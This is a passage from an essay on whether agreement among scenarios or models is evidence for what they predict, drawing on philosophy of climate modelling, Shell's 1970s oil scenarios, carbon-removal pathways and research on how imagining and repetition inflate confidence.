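Lastly, agreement might make the evidence more secure, meaning that scientists would still have evidence if one of their assumptions failed. In the minister's audit, for example, the oil company's own forecast may still be sound if the grid operator's method of forecasting imports is faulty. The university's scenario would fail with the operator's because it uses the same forecast. For climate models, scientists often don't know which assumptions would fail together, or whether a single model's result counts as evidence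 for the claim.

Parker finds that scientists cannot justify any of the three inferences for today's models. The claims on which the models agree may still be true, and scientists may have other good reasons to believe them.

### Dethier's reply

Dethier accepts most of this conclusion but disputes the reason for it. He thinks the problem comes mainly from the questions scientists use agreement to answer, and much less from the models' shared defects. In his view, how much agreement raises confidence in a claim depends on the contrast class, the set of rival claims against which someone is judging it.

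Dethier's example is climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In it, every model puts the value between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, and the only rival claim is that it lies outside this range. Dethier gives two conditions that together guarantee that the models' results support the range. Each result must be at least slightly more likely if the true value is inside the range than if it is outside. Any tendency of the models to agree on falsehoods must also be too weak to cancel the product of the results' individual likelihood ratios.

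He thinks climate models probably meet both conditions. Leaving out or simplifying a process usually makes a model less precise, so a scientist should allow a wider margin around its result, but it doesn't usually make the true value more likely to be far from that result. A model that was worse than chance would have a serious defect, which scientists would probably have noticed when comparing it with observations. Groups of models also tend to spread out when they are wrong, so close agreement on an error should be less common than Parker's argument might suggest.

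Dethier shows how little is required by imagining ten models with a ratio of only 1.5 each, whose agreement is five times better explained by the claim being false. Multiplying the ten single ratios gives about 58, and multiplying that by the similarity ratio of 0.2 gives a joint ratio of about 12. This should raise a person's confidence in the claim from 50% to over 90%.

Dethier calls these assumptions pessimistic, but a fixed penalty of five is low if the models might be copies. In the gas example, with a 50% chance of copying, the similarity penalty is about 4.6 for five scenarios and 38 for ten. It grows almost as fast as the product of the single ratios, so the joint ratio for ten scenarios is 1.5, rather than the 12 that a fixed penalty of five would give. Climate scientists can rule out wholesale copying more easily, because they can inspect the code and their models give different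 values for climate sensitivity. Dethier's example is therefore more persuasive for climate models than for ten reports that all mention a gas shortage.

In his view, agreement can't favor one rival claim over another when the claims overlap. If every model puts climate sensitivity between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, every model also puts it between 1°C and 5°C, so their agreement can't raise the odds of one range relative to the other. The models also all agree that it lies between −100°C and 100°C. We do have reason to prefer 1.5–4.5°C to that range, but the reason is where the individual results fall, and a reader who asks only whether the models agree discards that information.

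Scientists can sometimes get round this when they know how accurate their methods are. In the early 20th century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared several ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. He knew roughly how far wrong each method could be, so he could check whether a single range of values lay within the expected error of all of them. One did, which was strong evidence that the true number was in that range. Climate scientists don't know their models' errors well enough to do the same.

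Most questions at the forefront of climate research are about overlapping ranges. In 2013 the IPCC judged that climate sensitivity was likely to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, although the models' values ran from 2.1°C to 4.7°C. It had weighed several kinds of evidence, and one question was whether the lower end should be 1.5°C or 2°C. Agreement among the models could not have settled that. Such agreement is more useful for the yes-or-no questions the public often asks, such as whether humans are warming the climate at all.

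### Some shortage, or which shortage and when

Five independent scenarios agree that power stations will run short of gas by the end of 2040. Their agreement can give the minister reason to favour a shortage over no shortage, because the two outcomes exclude each other. The scenarios also agree that the shortage will begin between 2030 and 2040, and that it will begin between 2032 and 2040. Both of these claims can be true, so the agreement gives her no reason to prefer either period.

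To learn when a shortage is likely, she has to look at the dates. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to a first shortage by 2035, 10% to one between 2036 and 2040, and 80% to none. If a shortage is coming, each independent team has a 40% chance of including one in the right period, a 20% chance of including one in the wrong period and a 40% chance of leaving it out. If none is coming, each team has a 20% chance of including one in the first period and a 20% chance of including one in the second. The total chance of including a shortage is still 60% if one is coming and 40% if not. In her set, the trade conflict leads to a shortage in 2032, and the other four scenarios have one in 2036 or later.

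| | Before reading | Knowing only that all five include a shortage | Knowing the dates as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shortage by 2035 | 10% | 33% | 8% |
| First shortage in 2036–2040 | 10% | 33% | 62% |
| No shortage by 2040 | 80% | 35% | 31% |

Agreement alone makes a shortage more likely but doesn't help determine which of the two periods it belongs to. The dates are strong evidence for the later period, and because most of them cluster there, they also make a shortage somewhat more likely overall. The figures are rounded.

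The result depends on the assumption that writers tend to choose the right period. They may have put the shortage near the end of the story because a crisis makes a good ending, or because the ministry asked about 2040. If so, the late dates reflect storytelling habits or the ministry's brief rather than when a shortage is likely. Each added detail, such as the date, length or cause of the shortage, needs its own evidence that writers tend to get it right.

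### From tested models to untested stories

Bayes' rule and Myrvold's formula apply to scenarios as well as to models, since they are only arithmetic about probabilities. Dethier's reasons for optimism are harder to apply to scenarios, because he presumes that a climate model is better than chance based on its track record, and most scenarios have no such record. A scenario team can also do worse than chance simply by setting out to surprise its readers, whereas a climate model would need a serious defect to do so.

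His argument that models rarely agree closely on an error also depends on a record of models' errors. For scenarios, nobody knows whether teams that are wrong tend to make different mistakes or the same one. The minister therefore has less reason to presume that her five scenarios are evidence for a shortage than a climate scientist has to presume that five models are evidence for a range of temperatures.

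Parts of a scenario may still have a track record. Suppose the grid operator has published import forecasts for 40 past winters, imports fell short in 10 of them, and the operator had warned of a shortfall before 6 of those 10. If it had also warned before 12 of the other 30 winters, the chance of a warning is 0.6 when a shortfall follows and 0.4 when none does, so the minister has measured the ratio of 1.5 instead of inventing it. However, the record covers forecasts for the next winter, and the scenarios look fifteen years ahead. She could use the ratio with some confidence for 2027, but for 2040 she would need a reason to think that whatever made the operator's warnings informative will still hold.

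## Testing whether the element has a cause that holds in every scenario

The minister could rely on the operator's warnings for 2040 if she knew of a cause that will still operate then. Such a cause is the strongest reason to believe in a recurring element, because it also affects futures that no scenario describes.

Planners sometimes reason the other way, from recurrence to certainty. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Assess What Is Certain in a Sea of Unknowns* advises teams to scan a finished set of scenarios for factors that stay constant, and to treat those factors as certainties that a strategy must cope with. But it also advises teams to identify certainties before writing the scenarios and to build the scenarios on them. If a team follows both pieces of advice, its scan will find the factors it built in. The scan is a good way to list candidates, but the team needs other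 evidence that they are certain.

### Wack's predetermined elements

Pierre Wack, who directed Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, called elements with a cause of this kind "predetermined elements". They are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which causes a flood within two days at Rishikesh, at the foot of the Himalayas. The flood reaches Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Anyone who knows about the rain and the course of the river can predict the flood, and writing five scenarios about Benares would not improve the prediction.

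Wack and his colleagues came to this idea after top managers found nothing they could act on in the set of four oil scenarios that all assumed a higher tax take in 1975. The planners then asked what each producing country would want to do, given its reserves, its need for money and its ability to spend money usefully, which Wack calls absorptive capacity.

They expected Iran to find more oil than it pumped for about five years, and less after that. The number of years its reserves would last fell steeply in all four scenarios, even though they assumed quite different levels of oil demand. Iran would therefore have good reason to stop expanding production and push for higher prices. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," Wack writes.

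Saudi Arabia had a different motive. In every scenario except the one with low growth, it would earn more than it could usefully spend. Inflation and devaluation would reduce the value of money in the bank, while oil left in the ground would keep its value. The oil companies' plans required the Saudis to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, and the planners concluded that no Saudi government could do so in good political conscience. Kuwait and Abu Dhabi were in much the same position. Algeria, Indonesia and Venezuela could have spent the money but lacked the reserves. According to Wack, no country had both ample reserves and ample ability to absorb the revenue.

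Meanwhile, the importing countries were about to need much more oil. American oil production had peaked, natural gas production had levelled off, and too few nuclear plants were working. Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20% a year. The planners concluded that demand for Middle Eastern oil would rise fastest when the oil's owners had the least reason to supply it.

In September 1972, Shell's planners presented six scenarios to top management. Three had an oil supply disruption around 1975. In the other three, the world had enough energy, and the planners used them to work out what that would require. One scenario required ten years of low economic growth, although a boom was beginning and governments would not accept the resulting unemployment. Another, called the "three-miracles" scenario, required great success in exploration, producers willing to deplete their oil for consumers'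 benefit, and no war, accident or unexpected peak in demand, because there would be no spare capacity to deal with them. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the necessary reserves. If three provinces all had to succeed and their chances were independent, the overall chance would be under 3% (0.3³).

Wack's confidence in the disruption came from the producers' incentives and from how much had to go right in the scenarios without one. It can't have come from counting scenarios, because the disruption appeared in only three of the six. In the 1973 scenarios the planners treated it as predetermined, though they didn't know when it would come or how high prices would go. They thought it could be delayed only if oil reserves comparable to the Middle East's were discovered in a place that could easily absorb the revenue, or if the consuming countries seized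 the oilfields.

However, a government's incentives are less reliable than a river, because a government can misjudge its interests, run short of money for a war or be replaced in an election. When one oil producer holds back supply, the others can also sell more at the higher price, so each has a reason to let someone else make the cut. Burt and Wright, in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*, trace predetermined elements to the underlying structures of a system. This is a useful guide to finding them, but for political elements, "predetermined" can only mean "very likely unless something changes the incentives".

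The planners who wrote the three scenarios without a disruption already expected one, and Wack presents these scenarios partly as a way to destroy the managers' assumptions. Someone who wants an alternative to look absurd can always make it depend on one more very unlikely development.

### Doubts about the Shell success story

In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo, and oil prices quadrupled. Shell's planners had expected the disruption to come about two years later, but it made their reputation. Harvard Business Review (2013) says that scenario planning at Shell "has never really been about predicting the future", yet its fame depends on an apparently successful prediction. People who have since studied the record disagree about how successful the prediction was.

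Jefferson (2022), who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that three scenarios in the company's January 1973 scenario book included discontinuities in the price and availability of oil before 1980. But the highest price in any of them was $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson had earlier given Shell's chairman a guess of $10 to $12, and he recalls that the actual rise was in line with what the two of them expected. By reasoning about incentives, the planners had correctly expected the price to rise but underestimated how much.

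He also dates the image of "the Rapids", the turbulent water Shell had to prepare for, to a book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Wack's article presents it as part of the 1973 scenarios. Andersson writes in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) that the planners were working on the Rapids from 1971. Jefferson joined after the events and stresses that his memories differ from other people's. Even so, the disagreement is a reason to rely on dated documents rather than on anyone's later account, including Wack's, published twelve years after the crisis.

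According to Andersson, a BP study had already predicted in 1967 that OPEC would constrain supply. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, notes that other oil companies also warned governments of coming shortages. These forecasts make Shell's scenarios look less special, but they hardly weaken the argument from incentives, since analysts elsewhere could reach the same conclusion from the same facts.

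Accounts also differ on whether the scenarios changed what Shell did. Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Turnbull reports that the historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts whether the scenarios affected Shell's strategy at all and attributes much of Wack's reputation to later self-promotion. Turnbull welcomes this correction but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence the company.

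Some of that influence was expensive. The head of planning later recalled that his team's work had led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. In 1973 Shell bought half of a company that was developing a gas-cooled reactor, and in 1981 it sold its share after concluding that nobody could build the reactor at a profit. The planners had good reasons to expect trouble with oil, but they needed to identify a separate cause that would make nuclear power succeed.

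Part of the reasoning about oil may also have been wrong. Jefferson recalls that many people at Shell, including his colleagues on the scenario team, expected the exporters to have serious difficulty recycling their surplus revenue, and that the exporters had no such difficulty. If surplus money was easier to use than Wack supposed, the exporters had a weaker motive for leaving oil in the ground. A correct prediction therefore doesn't prove that every part of the mechanism behind it was correct. The oil prediction is also a single case, and business schools probably wouldn't have made it famous if the embargo had never happened.

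### Agreement among models that share a cause

Philosophers of science have argued for decades over whether agreement among models can help identify a real cause. Robustness analysis is the practice of checking whether a result survives when the assumptions behind it change. Richard Levins introduced it for biology in 1966, using models that made different simplifications but shared one biological assumption. He thought that if they all gave the same result, the result came from that assumption.

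Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that this seems to produce knowledge without any data. Agreement proves a result only if at least one of the models is true, which we rarely know. If all the models are false, or we can't tell whether any is true, it is unclear why their agreement should be evidence for the result. In *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2014), Lloyd thinks they were probably right about predictions, but that Levins was making a different point. Levins replied that scientists do have data, which they use to support the common assumption and the various simplifications.

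Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) explains what the agreement contributes. His main example is a simple model of predators and prey. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators. Then

change in prey = rV − aVP

change in predators = baVP − mP

Here r is how fast the prey multiply, a is how often a predator catches prey, b is how many new predators each catch supports, and m is the predators' death rate. The populations stay constant when both changes are zero, which happens at V = m/(ab) and P = r/a. The ratio of predators to prey is then

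P/V = rb/m

A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so it always lowers this ratio. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and m rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio falls by 47%. A farmer who sprays both an insect pest and the insects that eat it may therefore end up with more of the pest.

The model is false, since prey don't multiply without limit. Suppose crowding slows their growth, so that rV becomes rV(1 − V/K), where K is the largest number of prey the land can support. The prey still settle at m/(ab), while the predators settle at (r/a)(1 − V/K). The pesticide still raises the number of prey and lowers the number of predators. The result holds in both models because they have the same causal structure, in which predators depend on prey for their growth and prey die mainly because predators eat them.

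Weisberg concludes that agreement of this kind supports the conditional claim that if a real population has this structure, and nothing else interferes, spraying will favour the prey. Orzack and Sober are right that agreement alone doesn't show what will happen in a particular field, because biologists still have to check whether the population there has that structure. But agreement among varied models helps them by showing which assumption produces the result, and so which one they should check.

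Lloyd applies this approach to climate models, discussing 14 that scientists used for 58 simulations of the twentieth century. All of them included greenhouse gases as a cause of climate change, and all produced warming late in the century. The models differ in how they represent clouds, convection and ocean mixing, but they share a "causal core", the equations for how greenhouse gases absorb and emit energy. Laboratory measurements support these equations, other observations support many of the varying assumptions, and the thermometer record matches the simulated warming. Lloyd argues that this evidence together supports the causal core and, through it, the models' results.

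Parker instead asked whether agreement among models makes a prediction more credible, which calls for models that should be as different from one another as possible. Lloyd asks whether a particular cause deserves confidence, so the models must share that cause while differing in other respects. The two conclusions are compatible, because a scientist can trust the models' account of greenhouse warming without trusting their agreement about rainfall in one region, which depends on how they all represent clouds.

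On Lloyd's approach, the minister's five scenarios could help to support only the cause they share, which is the country's dependence on imports. Even a well-supported cause may be a poor predictor. In Lloyd's example, exposure to the measles virus explains every case of measles, but only a small percentage of the people exposed fall ill. Similarly, dependence on imports could explain every future gas shortage in the country, even if shortages turn out to be rare.

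### Testing the gas shortage

To test for a cause, the minister should first state the mechanism precisely enough that someone could show it is wrong. "Gas markets are fragile" is too vague. Her team might claim that by 2040 the country's own field will supply so little gas that losing one large import source will leave power stations short. Suppose the stations need 100 units on a cold day. In 2024 the field can supply 40 units, a pipeline from the main foreign supplier 30, and the import terminals 75, for a total of 145. Losing the pipeline would leave 115, which is still enough. In 2040 the field supplies only 5, so the total is 110, and losing the pipeline leaves 80, which is 20 too few.

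She then needs evidence from outside the scenarios for each part of this claim. Production records and pressure measurements can show how fast the field is emptying, and engineers know what the terminals can deliver. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East lists physical conditions, expert knowledge, past commitments, political and economic interests, and cultural norms as places to look for things that will not change. It also warns that institutions that once seemed immovable have recently been openly challenged. The minister should therefore be more confident that the field will be nearly empty than that a trade policy will last until 2040.

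Her next step is to change one assumption at a time and see whether the shortage remains.

| Assumption changed | Gas available in 2040 | Gas needed | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the pipeline is lost) | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| The field still supplies 40 | 115 | 100 | None |
| Storage can release 25 | 105 | 100 | None |
| Demand is a quarter lower | 80 | 75 | None |
| The pipeline keeps working | 110 | 100 | None |

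Any one of these four changes prevents the shortage, so the empty field does not cause one by itself. But changing one assumption at a time can mislead, because changes interact. Storage makes up for the loss of the pipeline, but if a terminal that supplies 15 units also closes, only 90 units are left and the shortage returns.

Finally, someone should try to write a counter-scenario, a coherent story without the shortage. It should keep everything that the evidence supports, including the empty field, because imagining a new gas field would avoid the question. In this case the story is easy to write. A brief cut in deliveries in 2029 frightens the government into paying for storage, so the power stations keep running when the supplier breaks its contracts in 2036. Each step has precedents, so the shortage is not predetermined. The evidence does support the conclusion that the country will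 lose its spare supply, and that a single broken contract will then be enough to cause a shortage unless the country builds storage or cuts demand. This conclusion is more useful to a minister deciding whether to build storage than a count of the scenarios that include a shortage.

If the attempt had failed, the failure would have counted as evidence only to the extent that the writers were able and willing to succeed. Suppose that if a shortage is unavoidable, any team would fail 80% of the time and otherwise write a story it wrongly believes is coherent. If a shortage is avoidable, a determined team might fail 10% of the time and a half-hearted one 50%. Failure by the determined team then has a likelihood ratio of 8 (0.8/0.1) in favor of an unavoidable shortage, and failure by the half-hearted team only 1.6 (0.8/0.5). The minister should therefore give the job to people who doubt the shortage,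 not to the team that wrote it into all five scenarios.

### Carbon removal in climate scenarios

Climate researchers have run something close to this test on a real recurring element, bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). BECCS means growing plants, which take carbon dioxide from the air, burning them for energy, then capturing and burying the carbon dioxide released. If every step works, this removes carbon from the atmosphere. *Betting on negative emissions* (Fuss and colleagues, 2014) reports that 101 of the 116 scenarios in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report most likely to keep warming below 2°C used BECCS. At the time, almost nobody was doing it outside a few small projects.

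BECCS appears in 101 of 116 scenarios, but that count alone doesn't show that the world needs it to stay below 2°C. The causal argument would be that the world can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide for a given temperature and can't cut emissions fast enough to stay within that limit, so it must later remove some carbon. The limit is based on solid physics, but the claim that emissions can't fall fast enough depends on what the modellers assumed about costs, technology and time.

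Most of the scenarios came from models that calculate the cheapest way to meet a target over the whole century. They use a discount rate, which makes future costs count for less than present ones. Suppose avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020 costs $50 and removing a tonne in 2080 costs $200. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the later removal costs only about $11 in 2020 terms (200/1.05⁶⁰), so the cheapest plan is to wait. At 2% it costs about $61, so cutting emissions at once is cheaper.

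The effect is large in full models too. In *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, Emmerling and colleagues (2019) lowered the rate from 5% to 2% in a scenario with a fixed carbon budget. This cut the temporary overshoot from 46% to 16% of the budget and reduced the net removal needed over the century by about 300 billion tonnes.

Waiting is possible only if a study's rules allow it. Many studies set the target for the year 2100, so a scenario could overshoot it for decades and still succeed if enough carbon removal brought temperatures back down by then. In *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal* (2019), Rogelj and colleagues pointed out that this design favours late removal, and proposed limiting peak warming instead. A modeller can then decide separately whether temperatures should fall after the peak.

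Assumptions about technology also favored BECCS. The models generally allowed it to become available on a very large scale, at a cost that made it attractive as carbon prices rose. The price of solar power fell faster than most models had assumed, and when alternatives are cheaper, a model's cheapest path includes less carbon capture.

Modellers had tested the importance of these technologies themselves. The Fifth Assessment Report compared the cost of meeting a stringent target with and without carbon capture. Without it, the median cost rose by 138%, but that figure comes from only four results because many models found no solution at all. A model run that finds no solution adds no scenario to the database, so the share of successful scenarios with BECCS was high partly because many attempts to do without it had failed.

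A failed run can mean that the target is out of reach without the technology. It can also mean that the modellers set too low a limit on how fast demand could fall or clean technologies could expand. Readers can't tell which explanation applies by counting the scenarios in the database.

Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters (2016), in *The trouble with negative emissions*, objected that policymakers had hardly noticed how much the scenarios depended on unproven technology. They pointed out that the bioenergy crops could require one to two times the land area of India. They called negative emissions "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" because, if the technologies fail, future generations and poorer countries will have to live with warming that earlier emissions cuts could have prevented. They argued that governments should plan as if the technologies won't work at scale. This is mainly an argument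 about who bears the risk, and it would hold even if the technologies had a fair chance of success.

### A scenario without BECCS

The closest thing to a counter-scenario appeared two years later. Arnulf Grübler, who had refused to put probabilities on the IPCC's emissions scenarios in 2001, led a team that published *A low energy demand scenario for meeting the 1.5 °C target* (2018). The team asked how efficiently the world could provide the same or better heating, travel and other services that use energy. In their scenario, global energy demand falls by about 40% by 2050, even though population and incomes grow. Lower demand makes it much easier for clean sources to replace fossil fuels, and warming stays within 1.5°C without BECCS or any other carbon capture.

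This one scenario refutes the claim that every path to such a target needs BECCS, at least within the models that had seemed to support it, regardless of the other 101 scenarios. But it doesn't show that the world will manage without BECCS, or even that trying to is the safer plan. Global energy demand has never fallen by close to 40% while incomes grew, so the scenario replaces one unprecedented change with another. It also still relies on forests and land to take up carbon. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C used it as an illustrative pathway and found that all the pathways with little or no overshoot used some kind of carbon removal, so carbon removal was still a recurring element even though BECCS no longer was.

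Modellers replied to the critics in several ways. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues agreed in 2017 that negative emissions needed an open public discussion. In *Alternative pathways to the 1.5 °C target reduce the need for negative emission technologies* (2018), they modelled changes in diet and lifestyle, faster electrification and deeper cuts in other greenhouse gases. These changes greatly reduced the need for carbon removal but did not eliminate it. Riahi and colleagues (2021) ran several models without overshoot and found that costs were higher in the near term but the economy gained in the long run.

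Modellers also have a reply that depends very little on their models. Some emissions, such as those from farming, cement and long flights, are very hard to stop completely. If any remain, the world can reach net zero only by removing an equal amount. This is why the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report called some removal "unavoidable". Anyone can check this cause by subtraction, and it would hold in a scenario that nobody has modelled. It doesn't show how much removal is needed or which method should provide it. In the report's pathways to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, total removal by BECCS between 2020 and 2100 ranged from 30 to 780 billion tonnes.

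Delay has since strengthened the case for larger amounts of carbon removal. Forster and colleagues estimated in 2025 that, for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, the world could emit only about 130 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of that year, or about three years of emissions at the current rate. Nearly all new scenarios that end the century at 1.5°C will therefore overshoot it and return. Warming is roughly proportional to total emissions, at about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, so reversing a tenth of a degree takes about 220 billion tonnes of net removal. The target and the physics make large-scale removal necessary in these scenarios, whatever the discount rate.

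It is uncertain whether anyone will carry out removal on the scale in the scenarios. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024) put current removal at about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it from planting and managing forests. Newer methods, including BECCS, contributed about 1.3 million tonnes, less than a thousandth of the total. In 2025 the energy company Stockholm Exergi decided to build a BECCS plant that should capture 800,000 tonnes a year, a large increase for the industry but still tiny compared with the amounts in the scenarios. Storage may also limit removal. In *A prudent planetary limit for geologic carbon storage*, Gidden and colleagues (2025) excluded places where burying carbon dioxide would be risky and found room for about 1,460 billion tonnes. Using all of it for removal would lower temperatures by about 0.7°C, but carbon dioxide captured from fossil-fuel plants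 would take up some of the same space.

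## How writing and reading scenarios changes people's confidence

The minister could accept all of this reasoning and still be more confident of a gas shortage than her evidence justifies. People tend to judge an event more likely after they have imagined it, read about it in detail or come across it several times. She does all three when she reads five scenarios that include a shortage. Her confidence afterwards is therefore a poor measure of how much she has learned.

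### Imagining an event

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, 97 undergraduates were asked before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the other students did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted.

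Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no further difference to how likely they thought it was. So a scenario may raise a reader's confidence even if it contains no argument for the event. Carroll attributes the effect of imagining an event to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found similar effects in 1982 when they asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested. In another of their experiments, homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. Imagining an event can therefore change both what people expect and whether it happens. A minister who vividly imagines a gas shortage may build storage, making a shortage less likely.

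Koehler reviewed studies of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a broader explanation. To work out how something could happen, people temporarily assume it is true. They then weigh and look for evidence with that assumption in mind, and give less attention to the alternatives. Scenario writers do this for weeks, so the ministry's team has probably been affected more than its readers.

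### Meeting the same event again

When an element recurs across scenarios, readers imagine it repeatedly. *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) describes a 1983 study by Anderson, who found that the more often people imagined doing something, such as donating blood, the more they expected to do it. He told them not to imagine exactly the same event twice, so their task was rather like reading several scenarios with one element in common. But people largely control whether they give blood, and imagining it may have made them more willing. The finding may not apply to something like the gas supply, over which a minister has much less control.

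Szpunar and Schacter tested 30 students at Boston University to see how repeatedly imagining the same event affects how plausible it seems. Each student listed familiar people, places and objects, which the researchers combined at random. For each combination, the student had 12.5 seconds to imagine meeting that person in that place, with that object, in a way that could happen in the next five years and would feel good, bad or neutral. Each student imagined 90 events. The next day they imagined half of them three more times, took a ten-minute break, then imagined all 90 again and rated how plausible each was, from 1 to 5.

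| Kind of event | Imagined once that day | Imagined four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

Repetition made the positive and negative events seem more plausible, but the difference for neutral events could easily be due to chance. The students had learned nothing new about their futures between the first time they imagined an event and the fourth. They also rated the repeated events as more detailed, although the researchers had told them not to add details. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most tended to report larger increases in detail, ease of imagining and emotional arousal, but these are only correlations.

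This study is small and covers personal events, so it doesn't show how much five scenarios would change a minister's estimate. But it suggests that repetition raises confidence in an alarming element, such as gas rationing, more than in a dull one, such as a change in pipeline fees.

Repetition also makes plain statements seem truer. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to judge the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The students gave higher ratings to statements they had seen before, whether true or false. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found the same effect even for statements that contradicted what people already knew. Familiarity can be a rough guide to truth when several people have each checked a claim before repeating it, but in these experiments every repetition came from the same researchers.

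### Adding a cause

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning*, tested whether people who forecast for a living give a story a higher probability when it has more detail, although added detail should lower the probability, as the chain of ten steps showed. They recruited 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. Tversky and Kahneman also asked a similar question about oil, and had already asked 245 students in Canada one about a flood.

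| Who answered | Event alone | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US–Soviet relations suspended: 0.14% | Poland invaded and relations suspended: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000: 3.1% |

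The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high estimates. In every row, people gave the more detailed event a higher probability, even though it can't happen without the simpler one. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay on the experiment, points out that each group saw only one version. So nobody could have compared the two and taken "relations suspended" to mean "relations suspended without an invasion".

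The link between cause and effect seems to matter more than the amount of detail. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 115 undergraduates read about a man chosen at random for a health survey, and 58% wrongly thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at any age. When the question instead combined his heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, only 29% of another group made this mistake. A shortage caused by a trade conflict may seem more likely than a shortage from any cause, because readers notice how well the conflict explains it.

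The forecasters' two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. People who saw only the suspension may have rated its probability too low because they couldn't think of a cause. If so, the other version helped by supplying one. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to judge probability.

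They also describe the opposite error, in which people tend to underrate an outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A gas shortage may be such an outcome. If the minister had thought only of a trade conflict, the other four scenarios could correct an estimate that was too low. Her confidence should rise in that case, though she can't judge by how much from how confident she feels.

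### Consistent evidence that adds little

In the studies so far, people met an event or a statement with little evidence for it. The minister has five documents that seem to support each other, so her position is closer to that of participants in an experiment about test scores. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) asked people to predict students' average grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They told participants that every test predicted grades equally well, but that scores were highly correlated in one pair and not in the other. For half the participants, they swapped the test names between the pairs so that the names couldn't explain the result.

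Participants were more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance (t = 4.80, df = 129, p < 0.001). But the correlated pair predicts grades less well, because the second test mostly repeats the first. If each test has a correlation of v with grades and the two tests have a correlation of ρ with each other, the share of the variation in grades that they can jointly predict is

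R² = 2v² / (1 + ρ)

Suppose v is 0.4. One test predicts 16% of the variation. Two uncorrelated tests together predict 32%, but two tests with a correlation of 0.8 predict only 18%.

Kahneman and Tversky argued that people feel confident when the evidence forms a consistent picture. Two B grades, for example, seem a safer basis for predicting a B average than an A and a C. Correlated tests agree more often, so the overlap that makes the second test less useful also makes people more confident. Kahneman and Tversky called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

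Recurrence across scenarios creates the same conditions. Three of the minister's five teams relied on the grid operator's forecast, so the scenarios agree about imports more closely than five separate forecasts probably would. This agreement makes the set look stronger but adds little evidence. The minister may find it harder to allow for the overlap than the participants did. They knew which tests were correlated and were still more confident in the wrong pair.

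Consistency can still be informative. Participants already knew how well each test predicted grades, so they could learn nothing about the tests from agreement between two scores. The minister doesn't know how good her sources are, so agreement between independent sources can give her a reason to trust them. But copied and independent agreement feel much the same to a reader, so she needs the audit to tell them apart.

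Knowing about the illusion doesn't reliably remove it either. Kahneman and Tversky also studied experienced assessors at an officer selection board of the Israeli army, who predicted the final grades of over 200 successful candidates. The assessors knew that their judgments had only a modest correlation with later performance, about 0.2 to 0.4. With a correlation of 0.3, they should have predicted that a candidate they rated two standard deviations above the average (roughly the top 2%) would finish only 0.6 standard deviations above it. Instead, their predictions were almost as spread out as the actual grades, as if their judgments were nearly perfect.

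### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Consultants often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on experts in politics and economics by having some of them imagine various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) reports that the whole project involved 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends, and that it had collected 82,361 forecasts by 2003.

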